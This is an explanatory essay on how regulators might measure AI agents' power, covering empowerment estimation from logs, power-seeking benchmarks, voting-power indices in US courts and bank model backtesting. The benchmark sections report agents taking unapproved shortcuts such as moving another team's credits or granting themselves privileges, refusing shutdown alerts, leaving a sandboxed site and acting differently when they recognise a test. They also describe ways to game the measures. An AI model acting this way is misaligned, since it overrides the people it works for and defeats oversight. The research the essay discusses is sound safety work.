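An auditor who can't fully describe an agent's environment may still learn something about the agent's power from its past actions. Under the guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers would log an agent's inputs, the tools it calls, the results and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. The organisations that deploy the agent would protect the log against tampering.

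*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method that uses logs of this kind to estimate an agent's effective empowerment in bits, based on the actions the agent actually took. EELMA requires no list of goals or hand-written environment model, so it might avoid some of the choices that make the formal scores hard to audit.

### From text to bits

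Suppose a log covers 1,000 runs of the invoice agent, and the agent took the password in 500 of them. The administrator account came next in half of all the runs, but in every run where the agent took the password. Taking the password therefore doubled the probability of what happened next, which is worth log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Leaving it did the same for the limited account, so on average the choice carried 1 bit. For a state s, an action a and a later state s*, the contribution is:

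log₂[P(s*|s, a) / P(s*|s)]

Effective empowerment is the average of these contributions over the whole log. Song and colleagues choose the later state at random, with nearer steps more likely, so the result still depends on a discount rate.

If a log used a few fixed labels, an auditor could estimate these probabilities by counting. But most agents' logs consist of text, so counting would treat "Payment sent" and "Your payment has gone out" as two different states. If every state appears only once, the auditor never finds two different actions taken from the same state and so has nothing to compare. When Song and colleagues had a language model reword the descriptions in a simple grid puzzle, the average estimate obtained by counting fell from 0.134 bits to 0.011.

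EELMA first converts each page and action into an *embedding*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then trains neural networks on a matching exercise. The networks receive one moment from a run, the page that really came later in that run, and a batch of later pages from other runs, and they learn to give the real one the highest score. They do this once with the page alone and once with the page and the agent's action. After training, the scores are roughly:

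- Without the action: log[P(later page | current page) / P(later page)]
- With the action: log[P(later page | current page, action) / P(later page)]

Subtracting the score without the action from the score with it cancels P(later page) and leaves the contribution defined above. Averaging this difference over the log gives the estimate. The cancellation would be exact only with perfect training and an unlimited number of pages to compare. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can remain.

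### Puzzles and test websites

Song and colleagues tested the method on two puzzles small enough for them to calculate the true values. In one, an agent moved around a grid containing boxes, and in the other it moved disks between the rods of a Tower of Hanoi. They compared the estimates with the true values by *rank correlation*, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were between 0.80 and 0.94.

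A legal cap requires estimates that are accurate in size as well as correctly ranked. Rank correlation measures only the ranking, so doubling every estimate would leave it unchanged. The typical error was 0.056 bits in the grid, where the true average was about 0.13 bits, and 0.158 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where the true average was about 0.30 bits, so the errors were around half the size of the quantity being estimated.

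Rewording also affected EELMA's estimates, though only slightly in the grid. In the Tower of Hanoi, the average estimate fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025. Song and colleagues elsewhere give a typical error of 0.127 bits for the reworded puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with an average about 0.27 bits too low. If rewording had the same effect in office software, a supplier could change an agent's score by rewriting the software's status messages.

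The score also depends on how well the agent uses its options. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment in the grid fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the boxes and permitted moves stayed the same.

The more realistic test used WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues ran four models on four sites and compared each model's estimated empowerment with its average reward, which was higher when the model succeeded faster. Across the 16 pairs of model and site, the rank correlation was 0.39. The simpler statistics they tried, such as the number of different pages the agent visited, reached at most 0.16. But with 16 independent pairs, a rank correlation must be about 0.5 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. On three of the individual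 sites, the reported correlations were 0.83 to 0.94, each from only four models.

High reward is in any case an odd thing for a regulator to look for, because an agent can be good at shopping without having much power over the store. Reward was a sensible check for Song and colleagues because they wanted to measure general ability.

They also trained the estimator three times on the same logs, changing only the random seed. For GPT-4o on the forum site, the three estimates were 0.760, 0.715 and 0.656 bits. If the legal cap were 0.7 bits, an auditor who got either of the first two estimates would find the agent in violation, and one who got the third would not.

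### The password experiment

One of Song and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the invoice example. On WebArena's site for managing an online shop, agents normally start logged in. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and log in, which earned no reward, before it could start its task.

GPT-4o logged in in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step. Without that memory it failed in all 20 runs, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182 even with it. Song and colleagues then looked at the contribution of each username or password that GPT-4o typed. Averaged first within each run, valid entries scored 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094, a statistically significant difference. Averaging over individual entries gives somewhat different figures:

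| Entry | Valid entries | Average score | Invalid entries | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Username | 458 | 0.448 bits | 22 | 0.170 bits |
| Password | 244 | 0.210 bits | 265 | −0.152 bits |
| Both | 702 | 0.365 bits | 287 | −0.127 bits |

This result is impressive because nobody had given EELMA a definition of a password. An auditor can search a log for known login pages, but EELMA might also identify a kind of access that nobody thought to list.

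The numbers are less convincing. True effective empowerment can't be negative, so the estimates for invalid entries were too low by at least 0.094 bits on average, about a third of the score for valid ones. Valid usernames also scored twice as high as valid passwords, although a username gives no access by itself. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not significant, since there were only 22 invalid ones.

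Song and colleagues present the experiment as a case study of power-seeking, but the agent had to log in to do its job. WebArena's standard instructions give the address of the page with the credentials, so if the experiment kept those instructions, the agent was following directions. EELMA would have given the same score to a login that the shop's owner had forbidden.

### High scores without control

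On the forum site, Qwen2.5-32B did badly at its tasks but scored about as high as GPT-4o-mini and the more advanced o3. Song and colleagues found that the model had left the test site in 43 of its 106 runs, mostly for the real Reddit. The outside pages added variety to its results and raised its score.

This is a fault in a measure of ability. A regulator might want to know that an agent had left the system it was supposed to stay in, but the score alone would not show this, because useful work on the forum could produce the same score.

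A less helpful kind of error appeared in a customer-service test, where three sizes of Qwen2.5 handled retail requests with software tools and all failed at least 93% of the tasks. The smaller models scored higher on empowerment because they invented a variety of invalid commands, each of which produced its own error message. Likewise, if the invoice agent entered invalid commands into the accounting software and got a different error message each time, its actions would predict what appeared on the screen, and EELMA could give it a high score although no payment had changed.

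### Predictable agents and unused passwords

The most serious problem for an audit would remain even if EELMA's estimates were perfect. An action can't carry more information than it contains, so effective empowerment can never exceed the *entropy* of the action, which is how uncertain an observer who knows the current state would be about what the agent will do next:

I(A; S*|s) ≤ H(A|s)

If the agent always does the same thing in a given state, the entropy is 0 and so is effective empowerment. In the invoice example, the choice at the start fully determines which account comes next, so the two sides are equal.

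| Share of runs in which the agent takes the password | Effective empowerment of the choice |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

An agent that always takes the password gets the same score as one that never takes it. A legal cap on this quantity would most restrict an agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to take it.

The contributions of single actions are more useful for spotting unusual events. If the agent takes the password in 1% of runs, each instance contributes log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. If it takes the password in 99% of runs, each instance contributes about 0.01 bits. An auditor who relied on these figures would miss dangerous actions that the agent takes routinely.

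Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used the same property to train a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a standard assistant 78% of the time. Treating predictable typing as unimportant makes sense when the aim is to save a programmer's time, but a transfer of a company's money matters even when it is predictable.

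A company could easily exploit this. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how much. Setting it to zero makes an agent's actions much more predictable and lowers its effective empowerment without removing any of its permissions.

The score also depends on what the auditor counts as the recorded state. Suppose the agent takes the password whenever the day's first email mentions a locked account, which happens on half of all days. An auditor who includes the email in the state can predict the choice and reports 0 bits, while one who leaves it out can't predict it and reports 1 bit. A better log might therefore lower the score, especially if it includes the agent's reasoning, as the Singapore guidance recommends, because an agent that has just written "I will now enter the password" is very likely to do so.

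Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make a similar point about people. If an observer knows a person's goal, and the person pursues it without randomness, the person's actions carry no further information. They conclude that pursuing a goal and maximising this kind of information are opposites.

Effective empowerment also leaves out passwords that an agent holds but has not used. If the invoice agent works from the administrator account but has only ever chosen between A and B, its log looks like that of an agent that can reach only two outcomes, although its empowerment is 2 bits.

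Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, try to estimate maximum empowerment from logs. They use recorded actions and their results to learn where other patterns of behaviour would lead, then search for the pattern that gives the most distinguishable futures. They warn that effective empowerment can be a very weak lower bound on the maximum. They also found that existing estimators, including a version of EELMA, did not work well when adapted to this task.

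Their method is for simulated environments, where it helps an agent decide what to explore. The analyst must choose the number of behaviours, K, and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. Without the noise, in a predictable environment with continuous positions, any K behaviours whose paths never met would get the maximum score, even if they ended up a millimetre apart. The method also keeps the learned behaviour close to the recorded actions. If no recorded run used the administrator password, the data would not show what using it leads to.

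### The satisfaction floor

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using logs to monitor the power that people keep. They derive a *satisfaction floor* from two statistics. This floor is a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that outcomes give about a person's goal.

An auditor divides the log into windows, in each of which a user pursues one goal from a list of N. P is the share of windows in which the user achieved the goal pursued. K is the average number of goals on the list that a window satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them, so K/N is the probability of satisfying a randomly chosen goal by chance. If every goal on the list is equally likely, then:

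Goal revelation ≥ P log₂[P / (K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) / (1 − K/N)]

Suppose the clerk can have any of ten goals for a payment, such as sending it today, delaying it for a week or cancelling it, and each payment's outcome meets exactly one of them. Then K is 1 and the chance rate is 10%. If the clerk gets the intended result 80% of the time, the floor is 0.8 × log₂ 8 + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9), or about 1.97 bits. The maximum for ten goals is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If a new agent started overriding the clerk, the floor would be 0.74 bits if the success rate fell to 50%, and 0 if it fell to the chance rate of 10%.

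Below that point, the floor rises again. A clerk who never gets the intended result has a floor of 0.15 bits, because each result then rules out one of the ten goals. A law that sets a minimum would therefore also have to require that users succeed more often than chance.

An auditor can calculate a margin of error for the satisfaction floor with ordinary statistics, which is an advantage over EELMA. With 1,000 independent windows and a success rate of 80%, the 95% margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way, which puts the floor between 1.84 and 2.10 bits if the chance rate is known exactly. A court might find it easier to look at the success and chance rates directly. Converting them to bits helps mainly when comparing systems with different numbers of goals.

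The margin is valid only if the labels are right. For every window, the auditor must know which goal the user was pursuing and which of the listed goals the result satisfied. Software can often check the result, such as whether a payment went out. The user's goal is harder to establish. The clerk could state it on a form before each payment, or the auditor could infer it from the buttons the clerk pressed.

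Inferring goals from attempts would bias the estimate. If the agent makes it impossible to cancel payments, the clerk will try a few times and then stop. Cancellation attempts disappear from the log, the success rate among the remaining attempts goes up, and the floor may rise even though the clerk has lost an option. Weighting goals equally is supposed to prevent this, but an auditor can give weight to cancellation only if somebody recorded that the clerk still wanted it.

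### Counting forbidden acts

Other researchers test agents and count how often they take more power than they should. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer in a sandbox, an isolated system where they could do no outside harm. The tasks included configuring remote access and creating user accounts. The agents didn't need to overstep to complete these tasks, but they had chances to, such as by adding their own access keys or giving themselves extra privileges.

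Azarm and colleagues varied whether they told the agent that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests, and whether they told it that they would review its work for shortcuts. Each model completed ten runs of ten tasks under each of the four combinations, for a total of 2,800 tasks. An AI judge looked for self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment, and concealment.

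The judge flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%, and human reviewers upheld 40 of them. Corrected for the judge's mistakes, the models' rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases were arguably confusion, since it tended to finish a task and start the next one in the queue before anyone had assigned it. To check the judge, the researchers also instructed Gemini to seek power, and the judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

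The measured rate of power-seeking depends heavily on which behaviors are counted. In the middle of some runs, Azarm and colleagues sent the agent a security alert, with the correct code, telling it to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the alerts, often because it took them for an attack. Although the paper's definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination, it puts these refusals in a separate category, "resistance to goal modification", and excludes them from the power-seeking rates. A regulator worried about loss of control might well have included them.

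*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reduced the role of judgment by having a program check the final state of the system. The study used seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits, and the agent can either request an extension or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Ten models attempted every task three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs.

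The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The program identified 84 of these, and the researchers added two after reading the logs. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of cases from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the agent that the stakes were critical made no difference. When the agents could not obtain the credits properly, one model transferred 500 from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

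The published differences between variants imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from two variants in which the rules permitted the shortcut. These were not violations, so a court would have to leave them out. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues included the two variants to find out whether agents take a shortcut because it is useful. Of the 18 cases, 17 occurred when the shortcut helped with the task and one when it didn't.

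Rates from such tests are hard to compare. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between a safe tool that kept failing and a harmful one that worked, while putting the agents under pressure such as a shortage of time or money. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time. For o4-mini, giving the harmful tool an innocent name raised the rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though its description still warned of the consequences. A legal limit of, say, 5% would mean little unless the law also specified the test.

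Some evidence suggests that test scores can predict behaviour in other tests. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 13 traits, including power-seeking, and grouped them into motive, capability and the ability to evade monitoring. They then multiplied the three group scores. Across 13 models, the product had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the models completed a harmful objective undetected in longer simulations. The correlation was 0.57 for individual models in individual scenarios. Because the scores are multiplied, a model that monitors always catch would score 0 however strongly it sought power.

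All of these tests measure an agent's propensities, not how much power it holds in a particular company. If the invoice agent passed every test and the IT manager then gave it access to the company's bank account, its test results would stay the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn against treating their rates as estimates of risk in deployment.

### Results on the five tests

| Requirement | EELMA | Satisfaction floor | SysAdmin | Instrumental Choices |
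|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed or observable inputs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Agreement between auditors | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Known error | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Predictability | No | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Resistance to gaming | No | No | No | No |

If a regulator prescribed the software and the random seed, two auditors with the same log would get the same EELMA estimate, but they would not know how wrong it was. In the grid puzzle, the typical error ranged from 0.034 to 0.054 bits depending on which text encoder Song and colleagues used, and it was 0.107 bits when they didn't adapt the encoder to the task. They could measure these errors only because they knew the right answers. A company would also struggle to predict its score, since EELMA can't produce one without logs from many runs.

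The satisfaction floor is easier to audit if users state their goals at the time, because auditors can then work from the same labels. A company could calculate the floor each month and notice a decline before it reached a legal minimum. The company could also game the floor by adding easy goals to the list, as it could with Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power.

SysAdmin relies on a judgment about which actions a task strictly requires. Human reviewers overturned 11 of the judge's 51 flags. They checked only a sample of the 2,749 unflagged tasks, found no missed cases and assumed there were none in the rest. *Instrumental Choices* needs less judgment, and a developer can run the published code before releasing an agent.

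The same openness lets a developer train an agent on the tasks until it passes. An agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they could not detect suspicions that an agent never wrote down.

Showing that a rate is low also takes many runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, but by a standard statistical method, the true rate for each on the same tasks could still be as high as 2.2%. If a law set the limit at 1%, a developer would need about 380 independent runs without a single shortcut to show that its agent complied.

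## The voting-power index in American courts

Courts in New York State have used a formal measure of power, the *Banzhaf index*, since 1967. It measures how often a member of a voting body could change the result by switching sides, if every combination of votes were equally likely. New York's highest court has required counties to calculate voting power this way, but the US Supreme Court has twice refused to rely on the index.

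### Counting decisive votes

Many New York counties had a board of supervisors with one member from each town, although some towns had many times more people than others. *Weighted voting* gives the supervisors of larger towns more votes to correct for this. Walther (1976), in *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value*, credits the voting-power index to John Banzhaf, who argued in 1965 that boards were misusing weighted voting by assuming that a member with twice the votes had twice the power.

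Nassau County, on Long Island, shows the mistake. Its six board members once had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure, because even 9 and 7 make 16. One of them joined by all three smaller members had at most 9 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 14 votes, which was too few. The three smallest members could therefore never change an outcome.

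Six members who each vote yes or no can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. A member with 9 votes can change the result whenever the other two large members disagree, which happens in 32 of the 64. The same is true of the member with 7 votes. The index divides each member's count by the total for all members:

Index = (combinations in which this member can change the result) / (sum of these counts for all members)

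The three largest members each score 32/96, or one-third, and the other three score 0. By 1964 the board had changed the votes to 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2, with 58 needed. The member with 21 votes was still powerless, because 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 is only 56.

### What New York required

In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), the New York Court of Appeals considered two counties' plans to allocate votes roughly in proportion to population. Under Washington County's plan, each town would get one vote for every 279 residents. The largest town, Kingsbury, would have had 39 votes, cast by three supervisors, and the smallest, Dresden, two.

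The court, the state's highest, held that each legislator's share of the decisive votes, rather than of all votes, should ideally equal the share of the population that the legislator represents. A legislator who represented 60% of the population and cast 60% of the votes would win every simple-majority vote and so have all the power. A legislator who represented 5% of the population but could never cast a decisive vote would have none.

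The judges distinguished this voting power from influence. They saw nothing unconstitutional in some members swaying their colleagues through expertise, wealth or a good reputation. They also said that experience with a plan would not be relevant evidence, because the only test was the power each member had "in theory".

Neither county had calculated that power, and doing so would have required experts and computers. Judges normally presume that a legislature's acts are constitutional, out of respect for its considered judgment, but the court reasoned that nobody could make a considered judgment about weighted voting without a computer analysis. It therefore required a county that wanted such a system to pay for the analysis and show that its plan was valid. Judge Breitel dissented, arguing that the challengers should have to prove their claim and had not shown either plan to be unconstitutional.

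Nassau County's charter measured a supervisor's power by "the mathematical possibility of his casting a decisive vote" and required an independent computer analysis each time the county reallocated votes. The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York recounted this history in *Jackson v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (1993).

The county's 1972 plan gave the members 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2 votes and required 71 of the 130 to pass a measure. A computer counted the decisive votes, converted the counts into percentages and compared these with each town's share of the population. The Court of Appeals approved the plan in 1973. The most overrepresented place had 3.8 percentage points too much power and the most underrepresented had 3.5 too little, and the court considered the total of 7.3 points tolerable.

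Anyone can check this calculation, because the votes and the required majority are public. The published table gives the town of Hempstead's two supervisors 54.6% of the power. A recount gives them 30 of the 54 decisive votes, or 55.6%, so the table seems to contain an error. The discrepancy doesn't affect the total of 7.3, but it shows that an independent auditor can find an error in the index without confidential information.

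Auditors can disagree about whose power to equalise. The court in *Iannucci* compared the power of representatives, but Walther wanted to equalise the power of residents, which also depends on their chance of deciding who represents them. In a district of three people who vote by coin toss, each has a 50% chance of changing the result. In a district of nine, each has a chance of about 27%, so tripling the population cuts each voter's chance by less than half. In large districts, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the population. To equalise residents' power, a representative's power should therefore be proportional to the square root of the district's population instead of the population itself.

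Walther applied this standard to Saratoga County, where most supervisors cast one vote for each resident, and found that a resident of Saratoga Springs had six times the voting power of a resident of Day, the smallest town. Walther's replacement plan almost removed the difference, but it allowed representatives of only 36% of the county's population to pass a measure. Two auditors could apply the same index correctly and still recommend quite different numbers of votes for each supervisor.

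### The Supreme Court's objection

The square-root argument reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971). Voters in Marion County, Indiana, which includes Indianapolis, elected eight state senators and 15 representatives as a single district. The challengers argued that this gave the county's voters too much power. Suppose one district has ten times the population of another and elects ten legislators instead of one. A voter in the larger district has about 1/√10 the chance of deciding any one seat that a voter in the smaller district has, but votes on ten seats, and so has about 3.2 (√10) times as much total voting power.

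The Court did not dispute the mathematics but called the position "theoretical" because, as the challengers' own witness had conceded, the calculation left out party, race, previous voting and anything else that affects real elections. The challengers had not shown that the county's voters or legislators had more power in practice.

This was a serious objection, because the result depends heavily on treating each vote as a fair coin toss. If 100,000 other people vote independently and each is equally likely to choose either candidate, the chance of a tie that one more voter could break is about 1 in 400. If each has a 51% chance of choosing the first candidate, the chance of a tie falls to about 1 in 190 billion, even though the number of voters and the election rules are the same.

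The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the index in *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989). The board controlled the city's land and contracts and shared control of its budget with the city council. The mayor and two other citywide officials had two votes each. The five borough presidents had one each, although Brooklyn had 2.2 million residents and Staten Island had about 350,000. Brooklyn voters argued that this violated the principle of one person, one vote.

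The city used the Banzhaf index to defend the board. The members had a combined 552 cases in which one of them could change the result. Each citywide official accounted for 104 of these, or 18.8%, and each borough president for 48, or 8.7%. To find a resident's power through each official, the city divided the official's percentage by the square root of the population that elected that official. It then added the results for the resident's borough president and the three citywide officials.

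By this method, a resident of Staten Island had about 26% more power than the ideal and a resident of Brooklyn about 5% less. The city put the total deviation at 30.8%. The deviation was higher on budget matters because the mayor could not vote on them.

The Court preferred to compare the number of residents per vote. It used a calculation the parties had agreed on, which divided the citywide officials' six votes among the boroughs in proportion to population. Staten Island then had one vote for about every 271,000 residents, Brooklyn one for about every 771,000, and the city as a whole one for about every 643,000. Staten Island was 58% below the citywide figure and Brooklyn 20% above it, a total deviation of 78%.

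| Method | Total deviation |
|---|---|
| Residents per borough president, ignoring citywide officials (lower courts) | 132.9% |
| Residents per vote, including citywide officials (Supreme Court) | 78% |
| Banzhaf index (the city) | 30.8% |

The Court's method also depends on a convention. Comparing votes per resident instead of residents per vote would have given a deviation of about 154% from the same populations and votes. But courts had used the same population formula since 1971, so a city could at least know which calculation to make. Charo (1985), in *Designing Mathematical Models to Describe One-Person, One-Vote Compliance by Unique Governmental Structures*, found that different models gave the board deviations from near zero to 330%, and warned that the choice of model could decide the case.

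The board failed by every method in the table. The Court had previously treated deviations of less than 10% as minor, and Justice Blackmun wrote separately that even 30.8% was too large to be constitutional. A regulator might likewise be able to act on a disputed measure of AI power when every reasonable version of it gives a result well over the limit.

The Court agreed with the lower court that the index was unrealistic because it tended to ignore partisanship, race and voting habits. It added that the index did not show how the board worked in practice. The board's records support this criticism. Charo reports that 96.83% of its 13,380 votes between February 1980 and March 1983 were unanimous. If eight members had voted by coin toss, fewer than 1% of the votes would have been unanimous.

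A defender of the index could reply that a constitution should not depend on current voting habits. If a court used actual voting records, a town might need new weights after each election, and its residents might get less power because they supported the losing party. The New York judges had a similar reason for measuring power in theory. The Supreme Court also wanted to avoid following actual politics, and called measuring real legislative power "a difficult and ever-changing task". It chose to count people, which is easier and requires no assumption about how anyone votes.

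### Nassau County's second trial

Nassau County continued to use weighted voting after *Morris*, and eight of its voters sued. The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York ruled for them in 1993. The county argued that the Supreme Court had rejected the index only as a way to measure inequality, whereas Nassau used it to allocate votes. The district court saw no real difference, reasoning that an index too unrealistic to defend a voting system was also too unrealistic to design one.

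By then, a measure needed 65 of the board's 108 votes to pass. The last column below shows the index recalculated as if Hempstead's two supervisors always voted together, as the plaintiffs said they usually did.

| Town or city | Votes | Share of population | Power, all voting independently | Power, Hempstead voting as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead | 30 and 28 | 55.9% | 53.8% | 70% |
| Oyster Bay | 22 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 10% |
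| North Hempstead | 15 | 16.5% | 17.3% | 10% |
| Long Beach | 7 | 2.6% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Glen Cove | 6 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

Treating Hempstead's two supervisors as one voter changes every figure in the column and reduces Glen Cove's voting power to zero. If Hempstead's 58 votes are always cast together, adding Glen Cove's votes brings the total to only 64, one short of a majority. Banzhaf told the court that Nassau had applied the index incorrectly. Elsewhere, he had made the related point that Hempstead's power was not the sum of its two supervisors' power.

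The independent column also shows how unevenly power responds to votes. Long Beach had one vote more than Glen Cove but three times the power. When passage required 72 votes, Oyster Bay, with 22 votes, had the same power as North Hempstead, with 15. If a company were subject to an index like this, a small change to its system could leave its score unchanged or multiply it several times.

The parties also disagreed about how to turn the gaps into a single number. The county subtracted percentages, so Long Beach had 3.2 points too much power, and the total deviation was about 5.3 points. An expert for the plaintiffs divided each gap by the town's ideal share. By that measure, Long Beach had more than twice its ideal share, and the expert put the total deviation at 136%. The court calculated a third figure, 156.44%, from the population per supervisor. This figure ignored the weighted votes.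 It treated a supervisor with 30 votes like one with six, so it is little help in judging whether the weights were fair.

The court's better reason for its decision was the system's complexity. The calculations were "completely incomprehensible to most citizens", and voters would more easily understand equal districts with one representative each. This objection applies even if the calculations are accurate. A company's engineers might predict a complicated score well, but the people the law protects would have to take the result on trust.

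### A veto for Victor

The ruling did not end weighted voting elsewhere in the state. Walther counted at least 22 counties that used it in 1976, and *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) found 16 that still do. These counties try to assign votes so that each town's power is close to its share of the population. The study's own search for such an assignment starts with votes proportional to population, repeatedly adjusts one town's votes by a small random amount, and stops after 1,000 steps without improvement.

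One of the co-authors did this work for Ontario County, whose board has 21 members and needed separate sets of votes for different majorities. For measures that need three-quarters of the votes, the search gave the town of Victor 26.5% of them, though it has only 14.1% of the population. Victor's share of the power was almost exactly right according to the index, but with more than a quarter of the votes, the town could block any such measure by itself.

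De Raaij and colleagues trace this to the coin-toss assumption. If 21 members with equal votes tossed coins, at least three-quarters would vote yes only about 1.3% of the time. At a threshold this high, the index assigns large towns less power than their share of the votes, so the search has to give Victor many extra votes to bring its power up to 14.1%. When they calculated hypothetical votes for all 16 counties at this threshold, the largest town in seven of them received a veto despite having less than a quarter of the county's population.

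A proposed revision of the index sets each member's chance of voting yes equal to the majority required, so the chance is 75% when a measure needs three-quarters of the votes. With this change, the largest town's votes stay much closer to its population in every county. The new assumption may be more sensible, but it can change the members' measured power even when the same combinations of members win. Suppose three members have 25%, 25% and 50% of the votes. Whether a measure needs more than 60% or more than 70%, it passes only if the largest member and at least one other support it. The revised index nevertheless gives the largest member 63.6% of the power in the first case and 68.4% in the second.

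### Two neutral assumptions

The Banzhaf index is closely related to POWER. Suppose that a Nassau supervisor with 9 votes, under the original weights, is equally likely to want a measure to pass or fail, and that the others vote by coin toss. The supervisor's vote decides the result half the time. When it doesn't, the result still matches the supervisor's preference half the time by luck, so the supervisor gets the preferred outcome 3/4 of the time overall. A supervisor with one vote never decides the result and gets the preferred outcome 1/2 of the time, which is also the POWER of the switched-off invoice agent when rewards are uniform.

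The voting-power index and POWER both rely on a neutral assumption about something the auditor doesn't know. The index assumes that other people are equally likely to vote either way, while POWER uses a uniform reward distribution to represent what the agent might want. An auditor who measures the power of an AI agent among people may need both assumptions. The Supreme Court's objection would apply to either, because a score that changes with an agent's assumed goals is as theoretical as one that changes with assumed votes.

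Unlike POWER, the index is calculated from a finite, written voting rule, so once the members and their votes are fixed, there is nothing else to model. Ontario County's 21 members can vote in about 2.1 million ways, which a computer can check quickly. Whether to treat Hempstead's supervisors as one member or two was a modelling choice, but there were few such choices and the parties could argue about each in court. By contrast, no document lists everything that an AI agent with a browser and an email account can bring about, and an auditor can always divide one outcome into several.

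The index might work for the parts of an agent's environment that have written voting rules. Suppose the company requires at least two of the invoice agent, the clerk and a manager to approve a large payment. Each vote decides the result in half of the possible combinations of the other two votes. If the agent obtained the clerk's login, it could cast two votes and decide every large payment, and the manager's power would fall to zero. An auditor could calculate this change in power from the approval rule and the login records, without knowing the agent's goals.

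But the agent might not need the login if it also writes the summaries that the clerk reads before approving payments, because it could get the clerk's approval by leaving out a warning. The index would not measure this influence, since it is calculated only from votes. The *Iannucci* court could accept an index that excludes persuasion, because persuading colleagues is a legitimate part of politics, but a regulator might consider an AI agent's influence over the clerk the main danger.

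The New York courts also had a standard to compare the index with. A town with 5% of the population should have about 5% of the power, so a deviation had a clear meaning even when judges disagreed about how to calculate it. An invoice agent has no equivalent share. A legislature that adopted a similar index would have to decide how much power the agent should have, because the mathematics does not determine it.

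## How banking, merger and AI law fix model-based numbers

The US Supreme Court called the Banzhaf index unrealistic because it ignored how people vote, but regulators regularly use other numbers that depend on assumptions. Bank supervisors use forecasts of trading losses, competition authorities use an index of market shares, and some AI laws use the amount of computation used to train a model.

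### Trading losses

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies needs *capital*, its owners' money, to absorb trading losses. How much it needs depends on a forecast of those losses. *Value-at-risk* is the loss a bank expects not to exceed on a given percentage of days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is £10 million, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred.

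The bank builds the model that makes this forecast, and it needs less capital if the forecast is low. Supervisors therefore use *backtesting*, which compares each day's forecast with the profit or loss that followed. The Basel Committee is an international group of bank supervisors whose standards governments write into their own laws. Under its *Application guidance*, supervisors count the *exceptions*, the days in the past year when the loss was larger than the forecast. An accurate model should have two or three in 250 trading days. The bank multiplies its risk figure by a number that rises with the count of exceptions.

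| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, older rules | Multiplier, newer rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow (amber in the newer rules) | 3.40 to 3.85 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The Committee also published how often this test gives the wrong answer. An accurate model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years by chance. A model whose forecasts cover only 97% of days has four or fewer in 12.8% of years. If daily results follow a normal distribution, that model's risk figures are about a fifth too low. If the limit were raised to ten exceptions, the test would almost never penalise an accurate model, but it would pass the 97% model 77.9% of the time.

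Because no single limit works well, the Committee chose three zones. In the yellow zone, the multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic.

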